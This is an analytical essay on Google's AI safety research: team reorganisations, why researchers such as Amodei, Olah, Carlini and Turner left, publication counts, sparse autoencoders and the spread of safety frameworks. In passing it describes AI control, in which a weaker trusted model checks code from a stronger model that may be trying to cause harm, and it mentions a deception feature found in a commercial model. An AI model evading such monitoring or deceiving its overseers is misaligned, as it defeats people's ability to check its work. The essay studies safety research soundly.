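Google replied that many of its teams work on safety and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would help them better inform its products. According to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, Helen King, a senior executive for responsibility, gave assurances about access, computing power, headcount and publishing. If Google keeps to them, the team may lose little in practice. But moving the team out of Google DeepMind conflicts with Google's own reasoning from 2024, when it brought responsibility researchers in so that they would be close to the people building the models. A team that reports to the company's lobbyists may also find it harder to publish bad news about the company's products.

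Most of this loss, if it is one, is to responsibility work rather than alignment research. News reports obscure the difference when they call the group Google's "AI safety team." The alignment team is a separate group under Shah and was recruiting in July. But it relies on partner teams for many of the tests used in its risk assessments under the Frontier Safety Framework, so those assessments would get worse if testing for biological or nuclear risks did.

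### Is one team enough?

Google has several safety groups. An outline by g-leech (2025) lists the alignment team, Frontier Safety, Gemini Safety, which works on current models, and Voices of All in Alignment, which works on pluralism. But the alignment team does most of the research on how to keep a very capable system from pursuing the wrong goal, and it calls itself the main group at Google DeepMind working on technical approaches to existential risk.

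The main argument for concentrating safety research in one team is that the work is more likely to survive when people leave. When Olah left Brain, the study of individual features soon left too. When Leike left DeepMind, other people were already working on the same problems, and debate research continued after Irving went to the AI Safety Institute. A team can also plan across problems, as in the 2025 paper, and has time for the slow work of getting a safety measure into Gemini. Brain's scattered researchers had no comparable way to turn the *Concrete Problems* agenda into a programme.

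But Google now has fewer independent opinions about what matters in safety research. In 2018 Olah's group, Kim, Goodfellow's group and DeepMind's safety team were studying different things for different reasons, and one group's mistake didn't affect what the others did. Shah once guessed that his own views determined about half of his team's priorities, though he called the figure a "completely made up number". Researchers on the team choose their own projects, but they have to persuade him that each one could plausibly help. If the team is wrong to put less effort into sparse autoencoders, few people elsewhere at Google are likely to correct it.

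So far the gain in focus seems larger than the loss of variety, since small groups are not much use if each disappears when one person resigns. Dependence on Google's management is a more serious problem than dependence on individual researchers, because a team can replace a researcher but can't choose where it sits in the company. The responsibility staff who asked to stay in Google DeepMind, for example, had no way to insist on it.

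## Why did safety researchers leave Google, and were the exits a cause or a symptom?

The exits from Brain between 2016 and 2018 look more like a cause of weaker research than a symptom of it, while those of 2025 and 2026 look more like symptoms of decisions by Google's management. The evidence on the early exits is thin, since neither Amodei nor Olah seems to have publicly blamed Google for his departure, but people who left later have said much more.

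If Google's research shrank because people left, Google could have repaired the damage by persuading them to stay or by hiring others. If people left because Google gave them too little room, their replacements would have met the same obstacles, and the research would have stayed thin even if nobody had resigned. We would expect to see different things in each case:

| | Exits as a cause | Exits as a symptom |
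|---|---|---|
| Before the exit | Productive research with support from managers | Blocked projects, stricter rules or too few resources |
| After the exit | A drop, then recovery if Google finds replacements | No recovery, and replacements leave for similar reasons |
| Later hiring | Google tries to fill the gap | Google hires for other work |
| Reasons people give | Something attractive elsewhere | Something wrong at Google |

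None of these signs is decisive. Google might have hired for other work because it didn't care about safety, or because hardly anyone was qualified to do safety research in 2016. The reasons people give for leaving are especially unreliable. People who have just resigned may want to stay on good terms with old colleagues, and years later they may remember events in a way that suits a new employer. The exits can also be both a symptom and a cause, if strict rules drive out one researcher and that loss persuades others to go.

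### Amodei and Olah

Amodei's comments soon after he left Google don't suggest that safety research had been impossible there. According to jefftk's *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a blogger's summary of a talk with him, Amodei thought that the most valuable safety research also helped with present-day problems and could be pursued like any other machine learning research. On that view, an ordinary industrial lab like Brain was a suitable place for it.

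OpenAI had other attractions for Amodei. Two of his *Concrete Problems* coauthors, Schulman and Christiano, worked there, and the notes to 80,000 Hours' *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017) name Christiano as a colleague on safety work. By November 2017 Amodei was team lead for safety research, according to TWIML's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017).

OpenAI was also openly trying to build AGI, whereas Brain's interests were broader. Ziegler told Wiblin and Harris that he was excited to see safety in OpenAI's mission statement. Someone worried about very capable systems might reasonably prefer a lab that was trying to build them, even if Brain had never turned down a safety project. Amodei's exit would then be a symptom, in a mild sense, of Brain's interest in other things.

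Later recollections add little about why researchers left. In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation Anthropic released among its co-founders, one of them, evidently Olah, remembers sitting next to Amodei at Brain, and Amodei recalls writing *Concrete Problems* at Google. Another, apparently a journalist at the time, thinks he tried to interview Amodei in 2015 and had to deal with Google's public relations staff. The speakers remember this period fondly, and they have a company to promote. If the 2015 date is right, Amodei had probably spent only about a year at Google when he left, which was too short to show whether he could have built a safety programme there.

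Amodei's reasons for leaving OpenAI to found Anthropic are better known. He wanted to build a more trusted model, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). But he had left Google more than four years before he left OpenAI, so this doesn't explain why he left Google.

Google Brain seems to have treated Olah well. In its introduction to a 2021 interview with him, 80,000 Hours notes that he got an internship at Brain without an undergraduate degree. His group was productive and had its managers' support until shortly before he left, as we would expect if his exit caused the decline.

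It is harder to say why Google didn't rebuild the group. Its managers may not have thought feature-level interpretability was worth continuing, or they may have had nobody suitable to hire, since Schubert and Carter were at OpenAI too.

Olsson's move from OpenAI to Brain is evidence that Brain was not generally hostile to safety research, since it could still attract someone who had worked at OpenAI.

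### Carlini's account

Carlini, who published his reasons for joining Anthropic in March 2025, gave the most detailed explanation of anyone who worked on these subjects at Brain. He called his job at Brain in 2018 "a dream job" and said that no other place came close for doing open research on the problems he thought most important. In his view, this had changed because Brain had merged into DeepMind, whose leaders didn't support the kind of security and privacy research he wanted to do, but he said his colleagues and immediate managers had supported him in every way possible.

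His complaint was about publishing. He believes that research on security flaws should be open by default, and that scientific papers should be free of promotional language and legalistic hedging. He wrote that Google DeepMind's leaders didn't share these beliefs, and that getting a paper approved had become considerably harder since he joined.

Carlini's account is hard to reconcile with the claim that Brain had already become a poor place for safety research once Amodei and Olah left. He arrived in the year usually given for Olah's departure. If Google had driven the early leavers out by restricting their work, a newcomer studying how models fail should have noticed. Instead, he remembered those years as a good time and blamed a change that came five years later.

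Carlini's paper count alone would not have shown how hard it was for him to publish at Google. He warned readers that he might seem to have published without difficulty, when he had managed it only by pushing his papers through regardless of the rules. A less stubborn or less famous researcher might have given up.

Still, this is one person's account, and it has some obvious limits:

- Carlini works on security and privacy. Google had commercial reasons to want that research, so his happiness at Brain says little about how it would have treated somebody working on objectives or oversight.
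- He was comparing 2018 with a job he had just decided to leave, which may have made the earlier years look better than they were.
- He was about to join a competitor. He admitted that Anthropic had given him assurances that other recruits might not get.
- He published a much shortened version of what he had told his colleagues, without the specific incidents, so outsiders can't check who blocked what.

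Before Brain merged with DeepMind, Carlini had already complained about Google's lawyers editing one of his papers under review rules that dated from 2020. DeepMind's leaders may have made an existing problem worse rather than created it.

Other evidence supports Carlini's complaint. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, a month after he announced his move, that DeepMind had introduced tougher reviews and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Nolan (2026) recounts in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that work that might expose weaknesses in Google's products had become especially hard to publish. Much of Carlini's research is of this kind. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing.

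Carlini's exit looks like a symptom, because the restrictions came first and he left after trying for several years to change them. His exit could also have weakened Google's safety research, since the company lost one of its most experienced researchers on attacks against models.

### Turner's resignation over the Pentagon agreement

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, left Google DeepMind on June 9, 2026, because of what Google had agreed to let the American military do with its AI. He describes this in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, an article for the publication Transformer. He co-wrote *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, so his exit was a loss to the alignment team's research.

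According to Hassabis, the 2014 agreement to sell DeepMind to Google ruled out military and intelligence uses of its technology. Google's 2018 principles ruled out weapons designed to injure people and surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025, Hassabis co-wrote a post announcing new principles without those bans. Turner objected internally but stayed.

In 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models, which Turner took to include autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. He wrote a 25-page counterproposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Some fairly junior people reviewed it, but Turner says the senior staff never replied. A few weeks later, he learned from a Signal group that Google had signed. He had also urged Jeff Dean to threaten to resign,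 and guesses that Dean never did.

Turner's complaint is that safety-minded people had little influence over Google's decisions. He doesn't say that Google underfunded his research or stopped him from publishing, and such research can continue even as that influence weakens. When colleagues said they wanted to stay and steer the company, he replied, "What steering?" He argued that if they couldn't win a single binding restriction on autonomous weapons, they were unlikely to win anything on a less obvious question.

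This argument is persuasive about military contracts but doesn't apply as easily to technical safety, where Shah's team has had real, though more modest, influence by getting its methods into Gemini. Turner also concedes that Hassabis's presence may have averted something worse. Because the contract is secret, Turner's judgement that Google's terms were close to the worst he had imagined depends on press reports and what he could learn inside the company.

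Google's response to staff protests over military work changed between 2018 and 2026. In 2018, Google abandoned Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, after about 4,000 employees signed a petition against it, as IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* recalls. In 2026, another staff letter, with directors and vice presidents among its signatories, asked Google to reject all classified work, without success. The loss of safety researchers alone does not explain this change. Refusal had also become much riskier, because the government had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused the Pentagon's terms.

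The closest thing to a response from Google comes second-hand from Sofia Liguori, an AI research engineer at Google DeepMind in Britain. She said the company had encouraged worried staff to trust its leaders, which she found too vague. Turner wasn't the only person to leave. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several employees have publicly said they resigned over the agreement, though they may not all have been safety researchers.

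Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher, also reportedly moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in 2026, but his case is harder to use as evidence. His website, with a list of papers updated on June 2, still lists him at Google DeepMind, working on the later stages of training to make Gemini better aligned. Without a first-hand explanation, there is no good reason to assume that he shared Carlini's or Turner's objections. His departure would still matter, because a lab can't easily replace practical experience like his with published papers. He was one of the core engineers who first added probes to Gemini, according to *Arthur Conmy*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for safety researchers.

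### Was everyone leaving?

Safety researchers may simply have been part of a larger movement of people out of Google. Journalists most often quote a figure from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, which found that engineers were nearly 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than to go the other way. SignalFire uses a database of more than 650 million people and says its retention figures come from public LinkedIn profiles, where people may enter wrong or incomplete dates.

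The ratio covers engineers in general, so it can't show whether safety researchers were leaving faster than their colleagues. It is also unclear whether SignalFire adjusted for company size. Suppose 55 engineers move from a lab of 5,000 to a lab of 1,000, and 5 move the other way. The ratio of moves is 11 to 1, but 1.1% of the large lab's engineers switched, compared with 0.5% of the small lab's, so an engineer at the large lab was only 2.2 times as likely to switch. SignalFire said some of the imbalance was predictable, since Anthropic was the "hot new startup" and DeepMind had a larger and longer-serving staff.

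The same analysis gives two reasons not to blame Google for most of the imbalance. First, engineers were also 8 times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, so Anthropic was attracting people not only from Google. Second, 78% of DeepMind's recruits stayed for at least two years, compared with 80% at Anthropic and 67% at OpenAI, and that second-place ranking would be unlikely if people were fleeing DeepMind. However, Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautions that small headcounts and short histories make retention at the startups hard to assess.

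The ratio is also getting old. SignalFire (2026) doesn't update it, but The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* still repeated it in June 2026. Newer figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Nolan reports that Google DeepMind hired about twelve such people for every one it lost in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two for every one it lost in the third quarter of 2026. Of those who left in the latest twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

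A falling ratio of hires to departures doesn't necessarily mean that more people are leaving. A lab that hires 120 people and loses 10 has a ratio of 12 to 1. The ratio falls to 2 to 1 if departures rise to 60, but also if hires drop to 20. Google DeepMind was still growing, so its problem may have been partly that other labs were winning recruits it would once have hired.

Zeki's findings on particular fields show that the losses extended well beyond safety. Specialists in language models and multimodal systems made up 19.2% of leavers but only 15.6% of joiners. Thirteen of the 29 people (45%) named on the 2021 paper about AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, have also left. If 22% of staff leave every two years, about 1 − 0.78^2.5 = 46% will have gone after five years. This calculation is rough because SignalFire measured recent recruits, but it suggests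 that even a famous team's losses can be fairly ordinary turnover.

The most prominent people to leave weren't safety researchers. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, went to OpenAI in June 2026, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic within days. Jeff Dean left in August to found a startup called Discovery Loop with three other senior Google researchers. There is no sign that he left over the Pentagon agreement, despite Turner's lobbying.

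### Money and the move toward products

Current and former staff gave Nolan several reasons for the exits, including large cash offers from rivals, low morale, frustration at Google's position in the AI race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Both companies were preparing to list on the stock market in 2026, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic*. A researcher who joined before the listing could make a lot of money if the shares rose.

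The offer of shares can't explain the exits of 2016 to 2018, because OpenAI was then a nonprofit and had none to give. Shares may have influenced Carlini, although he said he had also seriously considered starting a nonprofit and had briefly thought about a university job. They don't explain Turner's decision, since he hadn't joined another AI company and was unemployed when he wrote his article.

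Money also doesn't always keep people. Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in the deal that brought Shazeer back from his startup, but he left again in less than two years. Anthropic attracted researchers even though Amodei was unwilling to match the enormous salaries Meta offered, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

A change in the work itself seems at least as important. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined DeepMind before 2023 had expected a research lab but ended up building products for Google. Mint reported that Jumper spent his last months there on coding tools. Carlini's complaint about publishing looks like part of the same change. Google had begun to guard its research from competitors, and its safety researchers had to follow rules designed mainly to protect commercial secrets.

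This makes the later exits a symptom of how Google ran research in general, not necessarily of any particular hostility to safety. But the same rule can do more harm in safety research. A team that improves Gemini can get its work to users without publishing anything. When a safety researcher finds a weakness that many companies' models share, the other companies can't fix it until the researcher tells them about it.

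### What later hiring suggests

Timing is less informative for recent exits than for early ones. Google DeepMind enforces noncompete clauses that keep some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months, according to Fortune (2025). A researcher who joins Anthropic in June may have decided to leave Google the previous summer, so a cluster of arrivals doesn't necessarily reflect recent events at Google.

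Hiring more clearly suggests that Google still wanted alignment research. The alignment team nearly doubled between the start of 2023 and August 2024, and Conmy joined in 2023. Google kept hiring interpretability researchers after the team lost enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders. Stefan Heimersheim, who worked on mechanistic interpretability at Apollo Research and then FAR.AI, left FAR.AI in February 2026 and is now at Google DeepMind, according to FAR.AI's *Stefan Heimersheim*.

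Safety researchers left OpenAI for Anthropic too. In January 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reported the move of Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's work on how models should respond to users in emotional distress. At Anthropic she reports to Leike, who had left OpenAI in 2024 complaining that it put new products ahead of safety.

Google can probably still fill a vacancy in alignment research, although it has to compete with Anthropic for the same people. Hiring would do less to address the grievances Carlini and Turner described, because a new security researcher would face the same publication reviews, and a new alignment researcher would work for a company with the same Pentagon contract.

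## Did gathering researchers in a few labs produce more safety research, and did Google benefit?

The researchers who left Google produced influential safety research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google has used some of it. It is less clear whether gathering so many of them in a few labs led the field as a whole to produce more. That depends on whether researchers become more or less productive as their lab grows, which nobody seems to have measured for AI safety.

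### When concentration raises total output

Gathering researchers in a few labs could have produced more safety research or less, depending on how a lab's output grows with its staff. As an invented example, suppose that 100 safety researchers work in two labs, and that a lab with n researchers produces n^a units of research. If a = 0.5, a lab has to quadruple its staff to double its output. If a = 1.2, doubling the staff multiplies output by 2^1.2, or about 2.3.

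| Split of 100 researchers | Total output if a = 0.5 | Total output if a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | √50 + √50 ≈ 14.1 | 50^1.2 + 50^1.2 ≈ 219 |
| 90 and 10 | √90 + √10 ≈ 12.6 | 90^1.2 + 10^1.2 ≈ 237 |

Moving 40 people into one lab cuts total output by 11% if a = 0.5 and raises it by 8% if a = 1.2. If a = 1, the split between labs doesn't affect total output. The two columns use different scales, so 219 and 14.1 can't be compared.

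Some features of real labs push a above 1. Software for examining a model's activations takes about as much work to write for 5 people as for 50, and a small group may not be able to afford a large model to study. People in a big lab can also specialise. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic, including separate ones for interpretability (led by Olah), control and model welfare.

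Other features push *a* below 1. Researchers tend to take the most promising projects first, so the fiftieth person to join works on something less valuable than the fifth did. People who share an office and a manager also tend to have the same ideas. But separate groups also duplicate each other's work, sometimes without knowing it. Arb Research lists two 2025 papers from different groups, both with titles that begin with "Inoculation Prompting". In this technique, developers ask a model to misbehave mildly during training so that it is less likely to misbehave afterward.

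My best guess is that a is above 1 for a handful of people and below 1 for a large department, so several medium-sized teams would do better than either extreme. The model also fixes the number of researchers at 100, but if Anthropic attracted people into safety who would otherwise have done something else, total output could have risen even if a is below 1.

A move that helps the field can leave Google worse off. Suppose a = 1.2 and Google's lab is the one that shrinks from 50 people to 10. Its own output falls from 109 to 16, while its rival's rises from 109 to 221. If Google can use a fraction s of what its rival produces, it has 109 + 109s before the move and 16 + 221s after it, so it is better off only if s is above about 0.83. If a = 0.5, Google is worse off even if it can use everything its rival produces. Brain lost far fewer than 40 safety researchers, but the same logic applies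 to smaller losses.

### Safety papers by company

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, tried to count what the leading labs publish. They collected 80 papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them by topic:

| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
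| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Deliberately misaligned test models | 1 |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted models | 0 |

Human feedback and interpretability account for 50 of the 80 papers. Amodei and Olah became known for work on these subjects after they left Google, which fits the idea that gathering researchers in a few labs produced more of the research that those who left cared about. Commercial incentives could also explain part of this pattern, since Delaney and colleagues point out that training on human feedback makes chatbots more helpful as well as safer. They found little commercial reason for labs to study interactions between AI systems or build deliberately misaligned test models, and expected both topics to progress slowly without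 outside funding.

Anthropic published most of the interpretability papers, 12 of 17 according to the study's text. The 17 is probably left over from an earlier version, since the total of 80 adds up only if there were 19 interpretability papers. Anthropic's share was therefore between 63% and 71%, if the 12 is still right.

That share may be too high. Arthur Conmy, then an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, estimated in the comments on a forum post about the study, *IAPS* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), that the data missed about half of his team's output. He named three missing papers, and including them would reduce Anthropic's share to 55–60%. He also named two others that would count under a looser definition, and objected that the study counted Anthropic's short research updates as papers but left out comparable blog posts by his team.

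Delaney replied that the search had covered company websites and certain keywords in titles, and that most of the missing papers were not on those websites and did not have those keywords. He declined to add them because correcting only one company's list would have been inconsistent, and said the study had let each company decide what to call a paper. That rule is reasonable for a quick survey, but it favours companies that apply the word "paper" broadly.

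Google DeepMind does much better in a count of conference papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026, and classified 2,328 as safety papers. Google DeepMind has at least one author on 107 of them, compared with 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic. But Anthropic publishes much of its research only on its website, so this count understates its output.

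*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a broader definition and identified 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities. It divided credit by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. Google DeepMind had more safety papers than any of the universities. But by citations, Anthropic and OpenAI came first, followed by Google DeepMind, and all three were ahead of every university.

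The citations suggest that the labs' work was influential, perhaps because their researchers had better models to study. They don't show that the work was better, since researchers throughout the field read about ChatGPT and Claude. The data also have some large gaps. Strauss and colleagues noticed that the 13,000 citations to an OpenAI paper on following instructions seemed to be missing.

The ranking changes with the method, as three of these counts show:

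| What the count includes | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI papers, 2020 to March 2025, adjusted for authorship (Strauss and colleagues) | 969 | 64 | 62 |
| Conference safety papers with any author from the lab, 2019–2026 (*How much of ML research is about AI safety*) | 107 | 74 | 51 |
| Selected safety outputs, 2025 (Arb Research) | 14 | 13 | 21 |

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to judge from titles which of the three labs' publications up to 2025 were about safety. It covered 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. Safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. But the count left out the separate blog where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research, so the fall could partly reflect where Anthropic posts its work. Google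 DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models, which makes safety's share look smaller there.

### Why these counts can't measure Google Brain

None of these counts can show what happened at Google Brain when Amodei and Olah left, because none covers Brain both before and after their departures. Delaney and colleagues start in 2022, years after both had left, and leave out Brain until it merged with DeepMind in April 2023. The Google DeepMind index behind *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* starts in 2023. Strauss and colleagues go back to 2020 but combine Google and DeepMind even for years before the merger, so they count a 2020 Brain paper under "Google DeepMind". They also cover only generative AI, which excludes most research on image classifiers.

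The conference count starts in 2019, with only nine safety papers that year. Researchers published far more than nine papers on adversarial examples at these conferences in 2019, so the classifier probably excluded most of the work by Goodfellow's group. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* starts earlier, in 2016, but it tracked DeepMind and OpenAI, not Brain. A usable trend would require compiling Brain's papers by hand from about 2014, with one definition of safety throughout.

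More fundamentally, paper counts don't separate a lab's contribution from its researchers'. Zach Stein-Perlman, who compiled *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*, argues that most of the credit for a lab's safety research belongs to the researchers. He says labs help by paying them and giving them access to powerful models, but also reduce how much they publish. If he is right, a long list of papers from Anthropic would mostly show that good researchers wanted to work there, and they might have written just as many elsewhere.

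Most safety papers also come from outside the three labs. The labs appear on at most 232 of about 2,300 conference papers, or roughly 10%, and the true number is lower if any papers had authors from two labs, since those were counted twice. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the count's list, but by 2026 only 150 of 954 did. The labs may have inspired some of the growth in safety papers, for example by making chatbots that academics could study.

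Ryan Greenblatt went further in the comments on Stein-Perlman's post, where he said he thought outsiders had probably contributed more to safety in total. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, since his own research on controlling untrusted models comes from outside the big labs. He also said that counting papers was a bad way to settle the question.

### What the leavers produced elsewhere

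The individual results are more informative than the totals. Amodei's best-known safety research after leaving Google is a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, written with Christiano, Leike, Brown and two others at OpenAI and DeepMind. A good backflip would be very hard to define in code, but in one experiment a simulated robot learned to do one from about 900 comparisons of video clips, which took less than an hour of human time.

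This method became the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies now use to train chatbots, and of the largest category in Delaney's count. It is a poor example of something Google lost, because DeepMind's researchers helped develop it about a year after Amodei left Brain, and DeepMind later used it in its own agenda and in Sparrow. If anything, the paper shows that changing employers mattered little when the labs published freely and worked together.

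Olah's research after Google is a better example. *Zoom In*, a paper by his OpenAI team, described a neuron that detects cars by combining simpler detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels. Its connections make it respond most when the windows are above the wheels. Feature visualization had shown what individual neurons respond to, and *Zoom In* explained how a network could build one feature out of others. Judging by its publications, Brain had no comparable project.

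At Anthropic, Olah's team became known for its work on sparse autoencoders. In October 2023 it published results for a very small language model. In 2024 it applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. Delaney and colleagues report that the team identified features related to unsafe code, bias, deception and power-seeking, and changed the model's behaviour by turning some of them up or down. Olah's team said that this only made it plausible that the method would be useful for safety.

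Anthropic shares credit for the idea with earlier researchers. Neuroscientists had used similar methods on images in the 1990s. Lee Sharkey and colleagues at Conjecture, a London startup, reported early results with sparse autoencoders in December 2022. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, a group mostly outside the big labs, published a paper on language models in September 2023, a few weeks before Anthropic's.

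This matters for the counterfactual. Had Olah stayed at Google, somebody would almost certainly have tried sparse autoencoders on language models by the end of 2023, because somebody else did. What the outside groups couldn't do was apply them to a large commercial model. That required access to the model, a lot of computing power and a team of engineers, so it is the best evidence here that a big, concentrated team can do something that the same number of scattered researchers can't. (The advantage shouldn't be exaggerated. Delaney and colleagues think academics are well suited to interpretability because improving the techniques doesn't require the largest models.)

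### How sparse autoencoders reached Google

Google DeepMind's interpretability team quickly adopted the method, publishing an improved design in April 2024, about six months after Anthropic's first paper, and another in July. Both papers are on Conmy's list of those that Delaney's study missed, so the study left out some of the clearest evidence that Google was benefiting from research done elsewhere.

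In October 2024, Shah and colleagues still hoped that interpretability would help with alignment and with identifying a model's dangerous capabilities. The team had released Gemma Scope that summer, but by March 2025 it had given this research lower priority because of disappointing test results.

In about a year and a half, Google read about the method, improved it, shared it and largely gave up on it. Google got the idea for free and avoided years of early research, but it did not get a safeguard it could put into Gemini. The negative result is still useful, and Google's team could only produce it so quickly because others had published the method in detail.

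Google has also benefited from Anthropic's work. Arb Research lists circuit-tracing tools that Anthropic released publicly in 2025. The tools worked with Gemma 2, one of Google's open models, so researchers outside both companies could use Anthropic's method to study a Google model, and Google paid for neither the method nor the research.

The outside research that Google DeepMind has found most useful may not come from the researchers who left. Shah told Wiblin that some of the most useful so far was on AI control, by Redwood Research, a small nonprofit. AI control means getting useful work out of a model safely even if it might be trying to cause harm. In one method, a weaker model that developers trust checks code written by a stronger model that they don't trust. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on AI control from any of the three labs up to July 2024, and the subject accounts for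 only 9 of the 2,328 conference papers.

This is one manager's opinion in an interview, but Shah leads the team that decides which outside ideas to adopt, and he had no reason to flatter Redwood. His opinion counts against the view that Google needed its former researchers to gather at a rival so that it could use their ideas, because a small independent group produced something at least as useful on a topic that the big labs had barely studied.

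### What Google's stake in Anthropic gives it

Google also owns part of Anthropic. Arb Research lists Google among the company's funders, along with Amazon and many investment firms. Court filings made public in March 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, with no voting rights or board seat. Anthropic has raised a lot of money since then, so the percentage has probably changed.

Google's stake in Anthropic lets it share in the company's financial success. If Anthropic's value rises by $10 billion, a 14% stake gains $1.4 billion, and some of that increase may be due to former Google researchers. Financially, Google therefore loses less when a researcher leaves for Anthropic than when one leaves for OpenAI.

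But Google's 14% stake in Anthropic carries no votes, so it gives Google no obvious way to see unpublished results, decide what Olah's team studies or have the team examine Gemini. Google can read Anthropic's published papers, but so can companies that haven't invested in it. The stake therefore does very little for Google's safety research unless it comes with agreements that neither company has made public.

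### What doesn't reach Google

Labs do not publish all of their research. According to Delaney and colleagues, a lab may withhold a result because it could help competitors build more capable models, because describing a defence could help attackers get around it, or because nobody wants to spend weeks writing a paper. They think robustness research is especially likely to stay secret.

Google also contributes to the problem. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that the whole industry published less in 2024 than in 2023. The fall was particularly steep at Google DeepMind, which they attribute partly to competition and partly to its work on Gemini. Amodei left Google in 2016 and wrote a paper with DeepMind the following year, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind now seem unlikely to jointly publish the method behind their next chatbots.

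Practical skill is also hard to transfer through papers. A paper on sparse autoencoders gives the equations but usually includes much less about failed training runs or how an experienced researcher can tell a meaningful feature from a coincidence. Google can best acquire this skill by hiring people who have it, as DeepMind did when it hired Irving, who had worked on debate at OpenAI. The studies of life scientists who changed jobs suggest the same, since people at the old location kept citing their papers but used them less in patents.

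Finally, Anthropic fits its research to its own models. The deception feature it found in Claude 3 Sonnet is a direction in that model's activations, and the same direction would have no corresponding meaning in Gemini. Google can copy the procedure, but it has to collect Gemini's activations, train new autoencoders and check every interesting feature again. It then has to fit anything useful into a product with many other requirements. Shah told Wiblin that this was the main bottleneck on his team. Published research helps Google least with this step, where an experienced researcher inside the company would be most useful.

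## Did the concentration make AI companies safer or less safe?

Safety researchers can also influence which rules a company adopts and which risks it refuses to take. Gathering them at Anthropic probably helped in one way, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind both adopted written safety frameworks after Anthropic published its own. But the most demanding promise in Anthropic's framework, to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, lasted less than two and a half years.

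### Setting an example

A company run by people who worry about AI may adopt an expensive safeguard before other companies will. If it still makes money, its rivals can no longer say that the safeguard is unaffordable. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "race to the top" and says it was one aim of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it published in September 2023. Another aim was to put pressure on Anthropic itself. Once a safeguard was a condition of launching a model, even staff who cared mainly about the launch had a reason to help build the safeguard.

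Anthropic says this worked. To meet its own requirements, it developed better classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. It activated this level of protection in May 2025, and some other companies have built similar classifiers to guard against biological weapons. Anthropic has a stake in this account, and the failures it admits in the same post support its argument for changing the policy.

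A lab of this kind can also study the most capable models directly, as Olah's team did with Claude 3 Sonnet. But the company then has to build such models and compete for the money to pay for them.

### How written frameworks spread

Safety frameworks offer the best test of whether rivals copy good practice, because their publication dates are known. In most of them, the company names a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, tests its models for that ability, and promises stronger protection once a model has it. Anthropic defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with required safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. It specified levels 2 and 3 in detail and left the higher ones largely undefined.

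OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind announced its Frontier Safety Framework on May 17, 2024, almost eight months after Anthropic's policy. Anthropic claims that both companies followed "within a few months", which understates how long Google took.

There is decent evidence that Anthropic influenced OpenAI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* credits other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies and encourages the rest of the industry to adopt similar policies. But according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, a small group called ARC Evals (now METR) helped Anthropic write its policy and published a general outline for such policies a few days later. OpenAI's framework is structured similarly to that outline. ARC Evals had also tested GPT-4 before its release,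 so OpenAI could have picked up the idea without Anthropic's help. The outline still needed a company willing to go first, which Anthropic did. ARC Evals itself began inside a research centre that Christiano founded after he left OpenAI.

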